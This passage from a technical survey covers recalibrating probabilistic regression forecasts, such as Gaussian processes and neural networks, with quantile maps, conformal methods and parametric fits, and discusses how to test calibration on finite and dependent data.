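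Smoothing gives a proper density but makes the tails less accurate. For example, if a Gaussian forecast has half the true standard deviation, its nominal 99% interval covers only 80% of outcomes. Even with unlimited calibration data, a map smoothed with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives this interval a probability of about 93% instead of 80%. The PIT density rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that smoothing on this scale flattens most of the peak at each end. Practitioners who need extreme quantiles should therefore compare the smoothed map with the empirical one in the tails.

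BCR-GP (Bayesian-calibrated residuals for Gaussian processes), a method by Pion and Vazquez, fits a distribution with two parameters to the standardised errors. It needs no separate calibration set, because it uses the leave-one-out errors at the training points. The distribution is the generalised normal, with density

β / (2λ Γ(1/β)) × exp(−(|r|/λ)^β),

where λ sets the scale, β the weight of the tails, and Γ is the gamma function. The standard normal has β = 2 and λ = √2, while β = 1 gives the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The corrected quantiles are m(x) + c_p s(x), as with Kuleshov's map, but c_p now comes from a smooth curve that extends beyond the largest error in the data.

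When there are few errors to fit, many pairs of β and λ fit them about equally well. Pion and Vazquez therefore sample pairs from their posterior distribution and select one using one of two rules. The cautious rule selects a pair with a high variance, which only 10% of the sampled pairs exceed when the tolerance δ is 0.1. The other rule aims for calibration and selects the pair whose distribution function stays closest to those of nearly all the other sampled pairs. In their experiments, the cautious rule with δ around 0.1 balanced coverage and width well, while larger values left the 90% and 95% intervals too narrow.

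BCR-GP has no coverage guarantee. Its distribution is symmetric around zero, so it can't remove bias or represent skewed errors. It also relies on the leave-one-out errors resembling the errors at new inputs.

### Split conformal prediction and the T + 1 correction

Conformal prediction turns the ranking argument for exchangeable data into a guarantee. The split version produces an interval with coverage level c in four steps:

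1. Train the model on the training set only.
2. For each of the T calibration points, compute a score that grows with the distance between outcome and prediction, such as |r_t|.
3. Round c(T + 1) up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest score. If k is greater than T, q is infinite.
4. For a new input x, predict the interval m(x) ± q s(x).

If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is at most q with probability k/(T + 1), which is at least c and less than c + 1/(T + 1). The same guarantee holds for a poor model, but its intervals are wide.

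Using T + 1 instead of T in the third step accounts for the new point. The table shows the average coverage of nominal 90% intervals with and without this correction.

| Calibration points | Using 0.9T | Using 0.9(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| 100 | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The correction is important for small calibration sets and negligible for large ones. It also shows when the data are too few to support a finite interval, since a 99% interval is infinite with fewer than 99 calibration points. In the earlier ten-point example, the conformal 80% interval uses the ninth-smallest score, 2.33. This gives an interval of 15.3 to 24.7 °C for the temperature forecast, compared with 15.3 to 23.8 °C from Kuleshov's step function, which had an average coverage of only 73%.

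The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as over new points. With 100 calibration points, the coverage of 90% intervals varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration points, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points. A user with one calibration set can therefore have intervals that cover 87% of outcomes even though the guarantee holds.

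### Conformal predictive systems

Split conformal prediction gives an interval at one level. To obtain a whole distribution, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal predictive systems, which rank the signed errors r_t instead of their absolute values. (Absolute values don't work here, because |y − m(x)| first falls and then rises as y increases, while a cumulative probability must never fall.) Suppose that i of the T calibration errors lie below the error that a candidate outcome y would have. The predicted probability of an outcome no greater than y is then

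(i + τ)/(T + 1),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Because τ spreads the probability evenly over each gap between ranks, the PIT values of exchangeable data are exactly uniform for any T, again on average over calibration sets. With τ = 0, the formula is Kuleshov's empirical map with T + 1 in place of T. Dheur and Ben Taieb accordingly describe Kuleshov's method as a special case of conformal prediction.

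Pion and Vazquez adapted these systems to noise-free Gaussian process regression (CPS-GP) without holding out any data. For a candidate outcome y at a new input x, the method adds the point (x, y) to the training data, computes the leave-one-out error of every point, and ranks the new point's error among them. If the hyperparameters are fixed, the new point's error minus that of any training point is an increasing linear function of y, so it changes sign at a single threshold. Computing these n thresholds avoids repeating the ranking for every possible y, which would be impractical. The predictive distribution is a step function with one step at each threshold. After the usual n³ computation, each prediction takes time of order n², as for an ordinary Gaussian process.

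Small datasets again lead to infinite intervals. With ten observations, a 95% interval from CPS-GP always has an infinite endpoint, and with thirty observations this happens for 45% of the values of τ. BCR-GP gives a finite interval in both cases, but relies on its assumed shape to do so.

CPS-GP loses its exact guarantee if its hyperparameters are estimated from the same data it uses for prediction, because the training points influence the hyperparameters and the new point does not. Pion and Vazquez measured the effect on a test function with six inputs, for which hyperparameter estimates are unstable. Their measure of miscalibration was the largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. With 30 observations, the gap averaged 0.17 when the same data were used for estimation and prediction, and 0.14 when the hyperparameters came from an independent dataset. With 120 observations,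 the gaps were 0.08 and 0.07. Using half of the 30 observations for each task gave a gap of 0.16 but raised the root mean squared error from 0.39 to 1.11. Pion and Vazquez therefore reused the data in their other experiments, which seems sensible if observations are scarce.

### One family of methods

*Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that includes both Kuleshov's map and conformal prediction. It combines a trained model, a score that increases with y, and an interpolation rule that assigns the i-th smallest calibration score a probability of about i/(T + 1). Kuleshov's algorithm uses F_x(y) as the score and interpolates linearly between the points. Vovk's conformal calibrator uses the same score but picks a random value within each gap. The plain error y − m(x) is another possible score.

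This family of recalibration methods also includes conformal intervals. Marx and colleagues prove that for every conformal interval with level c, central or not, some score produces a recalibrated distribution that gives the interval a probability within (1 − c)/(T + 1) of c.

Their main theorem applies to every member. If the interpolation rule misses i/(T + 1) by at most λ/(T + 1), then P(F_X(Y) ≤ p), computed with the corrected forecasts, differs from p by at most (1 + λ)/(T + 1). λ is 0 for straight lines but can be as large as 1 for Kuleshov's step function, which assigns i/T, so the bound doubles to 2/(T + 1). Kuleshov and colleagues gave no finite-sample result of this kind.

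The bound is smaller than the error to expect from a single calibration set, because it too averages over calibration sets. With 1,000 points and straight lines, the bound is 0.1 percentage points, but the typical error at the median for a single set is about 1.6 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as much data, as with any estimated frequency.

For Gaussian forecasts, F_x(y) and the standardised error r give the same ranks in theory. But computers round F_x(y), and in single precision every outcome more than about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean gets a PIT value of exactly 1. If the model is overconfident, many outcomes can fall that far out, and the map then treats them all the same. Marx and colleagues found r numerically more stable and often better, so it is the safer choice for Gaussian processes.

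In tests on 17 regression datasets, the framework's new combinations had almost no calibration error and were sharper than existing methods. Random interpolation, the only rule with exactly zero error in theory, was no better calibrated than the others, so there is little reason to accept its discontinuous forecasts. Models that predict a full distribution were not always the best starting point for recalibration.

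### A second Gaussian process for the quantiles

Except for the added constant, all these corrections to a Gaussian process leave the relative widths of its intervals nearly unchanged. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the predictive mean but discard the predictive variance. They take the quantile at level p to be

m(x) + c_p s_θ(x),

where s_θ(x) is the predictive standard deviation of a second Gaussian process with different hyperparameters θ. For each candidate θ, they divide the calibration errors by s_θ(x_t) and set c_p to the p quantile of the results, using T + 1. They then choose the θ that minimises the sum of (c_p s_θ(x_t))² over the calibration inputs, which pulls the quantile as close to the mean as calibration allows. Repeating this at several levels, under constraints that stop the quantiles from crossing, gives a full distribution.

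The experiments used 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing on six of the seven datasets, and a smaller share for training on the seventh. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. "Constant width" is the version of Marx and colleagues' method that ignores the predictive variance.

| Dataset | 95% width, uncorrected | Kuleshov's map | Constant width | Second process | Log score, Kuleshov's map | Log score, second process |
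|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Yacht | 11 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| MPG | 11 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Wine | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Concrete | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Kin8nm | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.65 | −0.54 |
| Facebook | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.60 | −1.3 | 3.6 |

The second process produced intervals between a third and just over half as wide as Kuleshov's map did, with almost the same calibration error. But the original models' intervals were up to six times too wide, and after Kuleshov's correction they were no narrower than intervals of constant width. The original predictive variance therefore contained almost no useful information about where the errors were large. The gain would probably be smaller if the original variance were better.

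The log scores are less favourable. The second process scored worse than Kuleshov's map on both Kin8nm and Facebook. On Facebook the gap was 4.9 nats, although its intervals were much narrower on average. A few outcomes must have had very low predicted densities. These were the only two datasets large enough to need a sparse Gaussian process, with 300 inducing points, so it is worth checking the log score as well as the coverage when applying the method to an SVGP.

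Capone and colleagues also compared the second process with the method of *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, which trains a neural network to correct quantiles. The network gave narrower 95% intervals on Boston and Yacht, but its calibration error was higher on all seven datasets.

Their theorem states the same bound of 1/(T + 1) as for straight-line interpolation, but the proof has a gap. It establishes the bound for functions c_p and s_θ fixed in advance, then applies it to functions chosen on the calibration data. A flexible enough θ could overfit those data, though the measured calibration errors suggest little overfitting with a handful of hyperparameters. Choosing θ on one part of the held-out data and c_p on another would restore the guarantee.

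### Recalibration during training

Instead of correcting a finished model, one can train it with the correction in place. The method in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, called quantile recalibration training, computes the PIT values of each batch of 512 training points and estimates their density q with the smoothed map. It then minimises

−Σ_i [ log f_x(y_i) + log q(F_x(y_i)) ],

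where f_x is the network's predictive density at input x_i. This is the log score of the corrected density that Diebold and colleagues had proposed for finished forecasts. The network can concentrate on what the map is unable to supply. If the noise has heavy tails and the network outputs normal distributions, for example, the network can fit the location and the spread while the map takes care of the tails.

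Utpala and Rai's quantile regularisation adds a penalty that pushes the network's own PIT values towards uniformity. The corresponding term in the loss above has the opposite sign. Training with the map may leave the underlying network less calibrated, because the loss depends only on the corrected forecast.

With a final map fitted to a separate calibration set, this procedure had a better log score on most of 57 datasets than an ordinary network, whether or not that network was recalibrated afterwards. The network without recalibration had more training data, because it was also trained on the calibration set. The procedure takes almost twice as long per batch.

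The experiments cover only neural networks. A Gaussian process that follows its training points closely would be a poor candidate, because its PIT values on a training batch cluster around 0.5. An SVGP trained with the PPGPR objective might be suitable, because that objective already uses the predictive density.

### Comparisons between methods

The published comparisons use different measures of calibration, so their numbers can't be combined. According to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025), the two most prominent measures for judging recalibration are Kuleshov's calibration error and one by Levi and colleagues, which groups points by predicted uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with the actual errors in each group. The studies below use neither and measure only calibration averaged over inputs.

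In Dheur and Ben Taieb's neural network benchmark, penalties during training improved calibration less than corrections fitted afterwards, but they offered a good compromise between calibration and sharpness. For each penalty, they chose the strength with the lowest calibration error among those that raised the CRPS by no more than 10%. Networks trained with common penalties also tended to be harder to recalibrate afterwards, so combining the two approaches may not help.

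Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute the advantage of corrections after training to the conformal guarantee. The T + 1 correction can explain little of this advantage, since it changes the probabilities by only about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 calibration points. The advantage more likely comes from using held-out data, because a penalty computed on the training set acts on PIT values that overfitting has already distorted.

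Pion and Vazquez provide the most direct comparison for Gaussian processes, on six noise-free test functions. They used 20 observations per input dimension, 4,000 test points and 100 repetitions, and estimated the hyperparameters and the corrections from the same data. In the table, BCR-GP uses the cautious rule with δ = 0.1, and the gap is again the largest distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal.

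| Function (inputs) | 90% coverage, uncorrected | CPS-GP | BCR-GP | Gap, uncorrected | CPS-GP | BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein-Price (2) | 85% | 87% | 89% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ackley (4) | 90% | 87% | 92% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hartmann (3) | 93% | 89% | 92% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dixon-Price (4) | 87% | 87% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 85% | 86% | 89% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
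| Branin (2) | 100% | 90% | 94% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Both corrections helped most where the original model was worst. On Dixon-Price and Rosenbrock, where the gap was already small, CPS-GP increased it slightly. CPS-GP also fell short of 90% coverage on five functions, which could happen because reusing the data to set the hyperparameters had voided its conformal guarantee. BCR-GP, which has no such guarantee, came closer to 90% on four of these five.

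Pion and Vazquez also scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS that adjusts for each forecast's spread. The only clear improvement was on Branin, where both methods lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.31 (lower is better). On the other functions, the score changed by at most 0.03.

The reported interval widths are hard to interpret. BCR-GP multiplies the original intervals by a constant, and on Branin it covers fewer outcomes than the uncorrected model, so its intervals should be narrower. Yet their reported average width is 1.81 times the original, perhaps because a few extreme repetitions dominate the average. The full conformal method of Papadopoulos, which also reached 90% coverage on Branin, had intervals half as wide as the original ones, as expected.

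No study compares all these methods on SVGPs. With tens of thousands of calibration points, Kuleshov's map and its conformal versions are practically identical, so the choice depends mainly on whether the user needs a density. With fewer than about a hundred points, a single scaling factor or a parametric fit is more stable, while a conformal interval makes fewer assumptions. If the original widths poorly predict where the errors are large, only a method that changes them can make the intervals much sharper.

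| Method | Data needed | Guarantee for exchangeable data | Form of the forecast | Effect on sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance factor | Small calibration set | None for coverage | Density | Same factor for all intervals |
| Kuleshov's map | Calibration set, large for extreme levels | Average error at most 2/(T + 1) with steps, 1/(T + 1) with lines | Steps or uneven density | One factor per quantile, relative widths unchanged |
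| Kernel-smoothed map | Calibration set | Approximate only | Density | As Kuleshov's map, but less accurate in the tails |
| BCR-GP | Training data only | None | Density | One factor per level, wider for smaller δ |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 9 calibration points for 90%, 99 for 99% | Average coverage at least nominal | Interval at one level | One factor, infinite with too few points |
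| CPS-GP | Training data, with hyperparameters from elsewhere | Uniform PIT values on average over datasets | Steps | Infinite intervals with too few points |
| Modular conformal calibration | Calibration set | Average error at most (1 + λ)/(T + 1) | Depends on interpolation | Depends on the score |
| Second Gaussian process | Calibration set, ideally in two parts | Only if θ comes from separate data | Density from interpolated quantiles | Much narrower in the 2023 tests |
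| Recalibration during training | Training set and calibration set | That of the final map | Density | Better log score on most datasets |

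## Testing calibration on finite data

A perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals rarely cover exactly 90% of a test set. If n independent outcomes each fall inside their interval with probability c, the observed coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). For 90% intervals and 100 test points, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets show coverage between 84% and 95%, so an observed 86% is weak evidence of overconfidence. A test with a 5% risk of false alarm needs about 840 points to have an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of 87%.

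Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, prove that the observed frequency at every level p of the calibration curve has variance p(1 − p)/n for a perfect model and at most 1/(4n) for any model. Estimating this frequency ten times as accurately therefore requires a hundred times as much data. They also simulate calibration curves for normal data and find that even a perfect model's curve can be far from the diagonal in small samples.

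### A band for the whole curve

Checking each level separately produces too many false alarms. If one tests the nine levels 10%, 20%, …, 90% with a 5% risk each, a correct model fails at one or more of them in about a quarter of test sets. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for all levels together. In the two-sided form used in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), the empirical distribution function of n independent draws stays within

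Δ = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. The PIT values of a calibrated model have the diagonal as their true distribution function. At 95% confidence, the calibration curve should therefore stay within 0.136 of the diagonal with 100 test points and within 0.043 with 1,000.

The band has the same width at every level, although the curve varies less near its ends. With 100 points, the margin for the 90% level alone is 0.059, less than half the band's margin. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves a version that adapts to a region chosen in advance. For levels above 95% and 1,000 points, the margin is about 0.02 instead of 0.043. Another option is to simulate uniform PIT values and adjust the margins at all levels until 95% of the simulated curves stay inside the band. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity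 and its Applications* (2021) describes this approach and a faster way to compute the same kind of band.

### The calibration error of a perfect model

Kuleshov's calibration error sums the squared gaps between nominal and observed frequencies, so chance alone makes it positive. For a perfect model the expected squared gap at level p_j is just the variance of the observed frequency, which gives

E[cal] = (1/n) Σ_j w_j p_j(1 − p_j).

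Foldager and colleagues derive this formula in their supplement, but a misprint in the main text replaces n with the number of levels. With weights of 1 and the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, the sum is 1.65, so a perfect model has an average error of 1.65/n. The error varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5/n, and it exceeds roughly 4.6/n in 5% of them.

| Test points | Standard error of 90% coverage | 95% band for the curve | Average calibration error of a perfect model | Value exceeded in 5% of test sets |
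|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | ±0.192 | 0.033 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±0.136 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±0.043 | 0.0017 | 0.0046 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) tested on a quarter of each dataset, so the smallest test set had about 48 points and a chance level of 0.034. Recalibration lowered the error by more than this in ten of the sixteen cases they report. For the neural network, it did so on every dataset except kinematics, where the reduction was 0.027. For linear regression, it did so only on auto, stocks and cpu.

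Using 0.034 for all eight datasets is strict, because most of them were larger. A dataset of 8,192 examples, the largest size in the study, leaves 2,048 test points and a chance level of 0.0008, so a reduction of 0.02 could easily be real there. Chance also raises the errors before and after recalibration by similar amounts, which largely cancel in the difference and leave random scatter. Averaging over the five random splits reduces this scatter but not the chance level.

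These figures assume nine levels. The 2018 paper doesn't state which levels were used for its table of errors. The caption of a calibration plot lists 0, 0.1, …, 1, but the levels 0 and 1 add nothing to the sum. If the table used 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, the chance level for 48 points would be 0.069, and only seven reductions would exceed it.

### The error of a fitted correction

The same band applies to Kuleshov's fitted map, which is the empirical distribution function of the PIT values in a finite calibration set. With 1,000 independent calibration points, we can be 95% confident that the fitted map is within 0.043 of the true R at every level, and therefore that the corrected probabilities are wrong by at most about 4.3 percentage points. This limit applies to the user's one calibration set, unlike the much smaller bound from Marx and colleagues.

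If a model is already nearly calibrated, this random error can be larger than the error that recalibration removes. With T calibration points, the corrected forecasts have an average true calibration error of about 1.65/T over the nine levels. With T = 50 this is 0.033, so recalibration would on average worsen the calibration of any model whose true error is smaller. Foldager and colleagues warn that recalibrating on few points can move a model in the wrong direction. When they used Gaussian processes to tune a neural network, recalibration raised the mean squared gap on a large independent test set from 0.019 to 0.041. However, that experiment used the model to choose its data points, so small samples may not be the only cause.

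Split conformal intervals use the k-th smallest of T calibration scores, and their coverage for new outcomes has an exact Beta(k, T + 1 − k) distribution. This is because replacing each score by its cumulative probability turns the scores into uniform random numbers, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them. For 90% intervals and 100 calibration points, the distribution is Beta(91, 10), which has the standard deviation of 3 percentage points given earlier. About 5.5% of calibration sets produce intervals with a true coverage below 85%.

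*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of this distribution shows how often a user gets a calibration set that happens to give low coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, for independent data with tied scores, the distribution of coverage is at least as favourable as a Beta distribution with mean c.

Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates how many calibration points a user needs. 128 calibration points are enough to give a 95% probability that the coverage of 90% intervals is within 5 percentage points of 90%. Getting within 1 percentage point with the same probability takes 3,448 calibration points, and getting within half a percentage point takes 13,821.

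A finite test set adds error to measured coverage. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), measured coverage has a Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution of the true coverage. With 100 calibration points and 100 test points, its standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points. A measured coverage of 84% could come from an unlucky calibration set, an unlucky test set, or both, and only more test data can distinguish these cases.

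### Summary measures and what they miss

The largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a correct model, this distance exceeds 1.36/√n, the half-width of the band above, in about 5% of test sets. Pion and Vazquez used 4,000 test points in their comparison of Gaussian process corrections, which gives a threshold of about 0.02. Their average gaps of 0.06 to 0.24 are therefore not just noise from the test set.

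The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance responds to any kind of departure from calibration, but it is a weak test for a forecast that is only somewhat too narrow. If the predictive standard deviation is 20% too small and the errors are normal, the largest gap is only 0.054, and it takes about 640 test points for the threshold to fall below that. However, the 90% interval covers only 81% of outcomes, and checking its coverage on 100 test points detects the problem about 70% of the time. With the same 100 points, the average squared standardised error, which should be 1 and is 1.56 here, detects it about 90% of the time. This average ignores the shape of the distribution, so it does not detect the miscalibration in the earlier example with heavy-tailed noise.

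Two other measures average the gaps instead of taking the largest. The miscalibration area is the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal. The integrated absolute error is the absolute difference between the coverage of central intervals and their nominal level, averaged over all levels. Pion and Vazquez prove that the integrated absolute error is at most twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, so a small distance guarantees that central intervals have close to nominal coverage.

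The reverse is false. Suppose each outcome is distributed like the larger of two independent draws from its predictive distribution. The PIT values then have the distribution function u², and a central interval at level c has coverage

(½ + c/2)² − (½ − c/2)² = c.

Every central interval has perfect coverage, so the integrated absolute error in coverage is zero, even though outcomes are systematically higher than predicted. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.25 and the miscalibration area is 0.17.

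These distances do not show whether the intervals should be wider or narrower. To determine this, Pion and Vazquez take the mean squared distance of the PIT values from ½ and subtract 1/12, its value for a uniform distribution. If the PIT histogram is roughly symmetric, a positive result means the intervals are too narrow, and a negative result means they are too wide.

### Binned variance checks

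Levi and colleagues call their grouped measure the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). To compute it, one sorts the test points by predictive variance and divides them into N bins of equal size. The error for each bin is the absolute difference between the root mean squared error and the root of the mean predictive variance, divided by the latter. The ENCE is the average of these errors over the bins.

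Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. With normal errors and n test points split equally into N bins, chance alone gives an ENCE of about √(N/(πn)). For 5,000 test points and 36 bins this is about 5%, which matches Pernot's simulations. Using fewer bins reduces this chance error but allows opposite errors within a bin to cancel, and *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) concludes that no number of bins is best.

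Pernot proposes computing the ENCE for several bin counts N, fitting a straight line against √N and extending it to zero bins. For a calibrated model, the confidence interval of the intercept should contain zero. For 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, the original study reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and considered it low. Pernot's intercept was 1.9%, with an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, so the predictions were slightly miscalibrated.

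One can also get a reference value for the ENCE by simulating outcomes from the predictive distributions and computing the ENCE on them. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, found that this value depends strongly on the assumed shape of the errors. In seven or eight of nine datasets from chemistry and materials science, the standardised errors were clearly not normal. The reference value is therefore unreliable if a method supplies only a variance, because the shape has to be assumed. A Gaussian process and Kuleshov's map both supply a full distribution, so one can simulate from the forecast itself, but a high ENCE may still indicate that the shape is wrong rather than the variances.

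### Kernel tests

A stricter test compares forecasts and outcomes jointly. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, test whether a model is calibrated among all cases with the same forecast, the goal that Song, Kull and Flach had set. Few test points share exactly the same forecast, so counting outcomes for each forecast doesn't work. Instead, they pair each forecast P with its real outcome Y and with an artificial outcome Z drawn from P. The model is calibrated exactly when (P, Y) and (P, Z) have the same joint distribution.

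To measure the difference, they use a kernel k, which gives a high value to two pairs with similar forecasts and similar outcomes. For two test points with forecasts p and p′ and outcomes y and y′, they compute

h = k((p, y), (p′, y′)) − E k((p, Z), (p′, y′)) − E k((p, y), (p′, Z′)) + E k((p, Z), (p′, Z′)),

where Z and Z′ are draws from p and p′. The average of h over pairs of different test points estimates the squared kernel calibration error. For a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the model is calibrated.

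Widmann and colleagues give an example in which a linear regression fitted to 100 points has predicted quantiles that look nearly calibrated on 50 validation points. Yet the kernel test rejects the model at the 5% level on the same points. The test can detect errors that cancel in the pooled PIT values, but only if the forecasts differ between the cases where the errors occur, because it pools inputs that receive the same forecast.

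The expectations in h have a closed form for normal forecasts with Gaussian kernels, so the test is easy to apply to an uncorrected Gaussian process. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) notes that such formulas exist only in restricted cases and proposes other tests. After recalibration with a step function, each forecast consists of T equally likely values, so the expectations are finite sums.

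The table summarises these measures. The third column gives the approximate average for a perfect model with 100 test points.

| Measure | What it checks | Perfect model, n = 100 | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 90% | One interval | 90%, standard error 3 points | Errors at other levels, unequal tails |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest gap in the curve | 0.09 | Moderate errors of width, errors in the tails |
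| Miscalibration area | Average gap in the curve | 0.03 | Large errors confined to a few levels |
| Integrated absolute error | Average gap for central intervals | 0.03 | Bias that preserves central coverage |
| Mean squared standardised error | Overall variance | 1, standard error 0.14 | Wrong shape |
| ENCE with 10 bins | Variance at each level of predicted uncertainty | 0.18 | Wrong shape, opposite errors within a bin |
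| Kernel calibration error | Outcomes given the forecast | 0 | Differences between inputs with the same forecast |

### Why a score is still necessary

Pion and Vazquez construct an absurd forecast that is perfectly calibrated on average. The true function is a constant c, the inputs x are uniform on [0, 1], and the forecast at x is normal with mean c + Φ⁻¹(x) and standard deviation 1. The predicted mean ranges over the whole real line even though the true function is constant. Yet the PIT value at x is 1 − x, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

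A forecast that is always normal with mean c and standard deviation 1 has exactly the right mean, but every PIT value is 0.5, so it fails any test of uniformity. Its average CRPS is better than that of the absurd forecast, at 0.23 against 0.56. Only a score like the CRPS or the log score penalises a forecast for being uninformative, so one of them should be reported with every calibration measure.

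### Dependent test points

All the standard errors above assume independent test points. Consecutive measurements from one vehicle, patient or weather station often share an error, so each adds less information than an independent case. Foldager and colleagues expect calibration curves to be even less reliable for such data, because correlation reduces the effective sample size.

Suppose the test points come in groups of m, and the indicators of whether each outcome falls in its interval have pairwise correlation ρ within a group. The variance of the observed coverage is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent points. With 1,000 test points from 20 trajectories of 50 points each and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 10.8. The effective sample size is about 93, and the standard error of the observed coverage for a 90% interval is 3.1 percentage points instead of 0.9. Adding new trajectories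 would reduce this error, but recording the same ones more often would hardly help.

In their depth-estimation experiment, Kuleshov and colleagues pooled all the pixels of the test photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, so the reported improvement rests on far fewer independent observations than there are pixels.

Whether the PIT values are independent depends on how the test points were sampled. If one draws the points independently from the whole population, their PIT values are independent for a given trained model, even though a Gaussian process makes similar errors at neighbouring inputs. The values become dependent when the sampling favours related points, such as those from the same trajectory or site. One can then estimate the uncertainty of the calibration measure by resampling whole trajectories or sites with replacement, recomputing the measure each time,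 and taking the spread of the results. Dependence within the calibration set needs the same treatment, since a recalibration map fitted to 20 trajectories is much less certain than one fitted to 1,000 independent points.

### A testing protocol

1. Set the test set aside before training and leave it untouched until the end. Choose the kernel, the number of inducing points and the type of recalibration map with the other data. If the data come in trajectories or sites, assign each one entirely to training, calibration or testing. Pion and Vazquez caution that cross-validation on the training points can give a misleading picture of calibration, because it reuses dependent data.

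2. Simulate a reference band. For an uncorrected model, draw n uniform numbers as PIT values, compute the calibration curve and the summary measures, and repeat this 10,000 times. For a recalibrated model, draw another T uniform numbers in each repetition, fit the map to them and apply it to the n test values. This includes the error of the map, which raises the chance level of the calibration error from 1.65/n to about 1.65(1/n + 1/T). With 100 points in each set, it is 0.033. For the ENCE, simulate outcomes from the predictive distributions instead.

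3. Report the calibration curve, the calibration error with its levels, the average interval width and a proper score, both before and after recalibration. Compare scores point by point, since both forecasts face the same outcomes. If the CRPS falls by 0.010 on average and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 1,000 independent test points is 0.006, and the improvement could still be chance.

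4. Repeat the whole procedure with new random splits, retraining the model each time, and report the spread as well as the average. The spread shows how much the result depends on the particular training and calibration sets. It is not a full measure of uncertainty, because the splits reuse the same data. Dividing it by the square root of the number of splits usually makes the average look more precise than it is.

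## What calibration on average leaves unchecked

Coverage, PIT histograms and calibration curves pool all the test points, so errors at different inputs can cancel. Suppose the noise is normal, with standard deviation 0.5 at half of the inputs and 2 at the other half. A model predicts the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. With unlimited calibration data, Kuleshov's map turns every forecast into the same distribution, an equal mixture of the two noise distributions.

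| Interval | Coverage, quiet inputs | Coverage, noisy inputs | Coverage, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% before recalibration, ±1.64 | 99.9% | 59% | 79% |
| 90% after recalibration, ±2.56 | nearly 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% after recalibration, ±0.60 | 77% | 23% | 50% |

The recalibrated model passes every test on pooled PIT values, yet outcomes at noisy inputs fall outside the 90% interval twice as often as they should. Intervals of ±0.82 at quiet inputs and ±3.29 at noisy ones would cover 90% of outcomes in both halves and be 20% narrower on average. Recalibration lowers the average CRPS only from 0.774 to 0.764, while correct forecasts would reach 0.705. An SVGP whose predictive variance barely changes with the input is in a similar situation.

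### Uninformative variances that look calibrated

Levi and colleagues objected in 2019 that forecasts can meet Kuleshov's definition even when their widths are unrelated to the actual errors. In their example, the outcome y has a standard normal distribution. The forecaster draws a number z from another standard normal distribution, independently of y, and issues a Cauchy distribution (which has very heavy tails) with centre 0 and scale |z|. The PIT value is then C(y/|z|), where C is the standard Cauchy distribution function. Because y and z are independent standard normal variables, y/|z| has a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are uniform even though the width of each forecast is random and unrelated to y.

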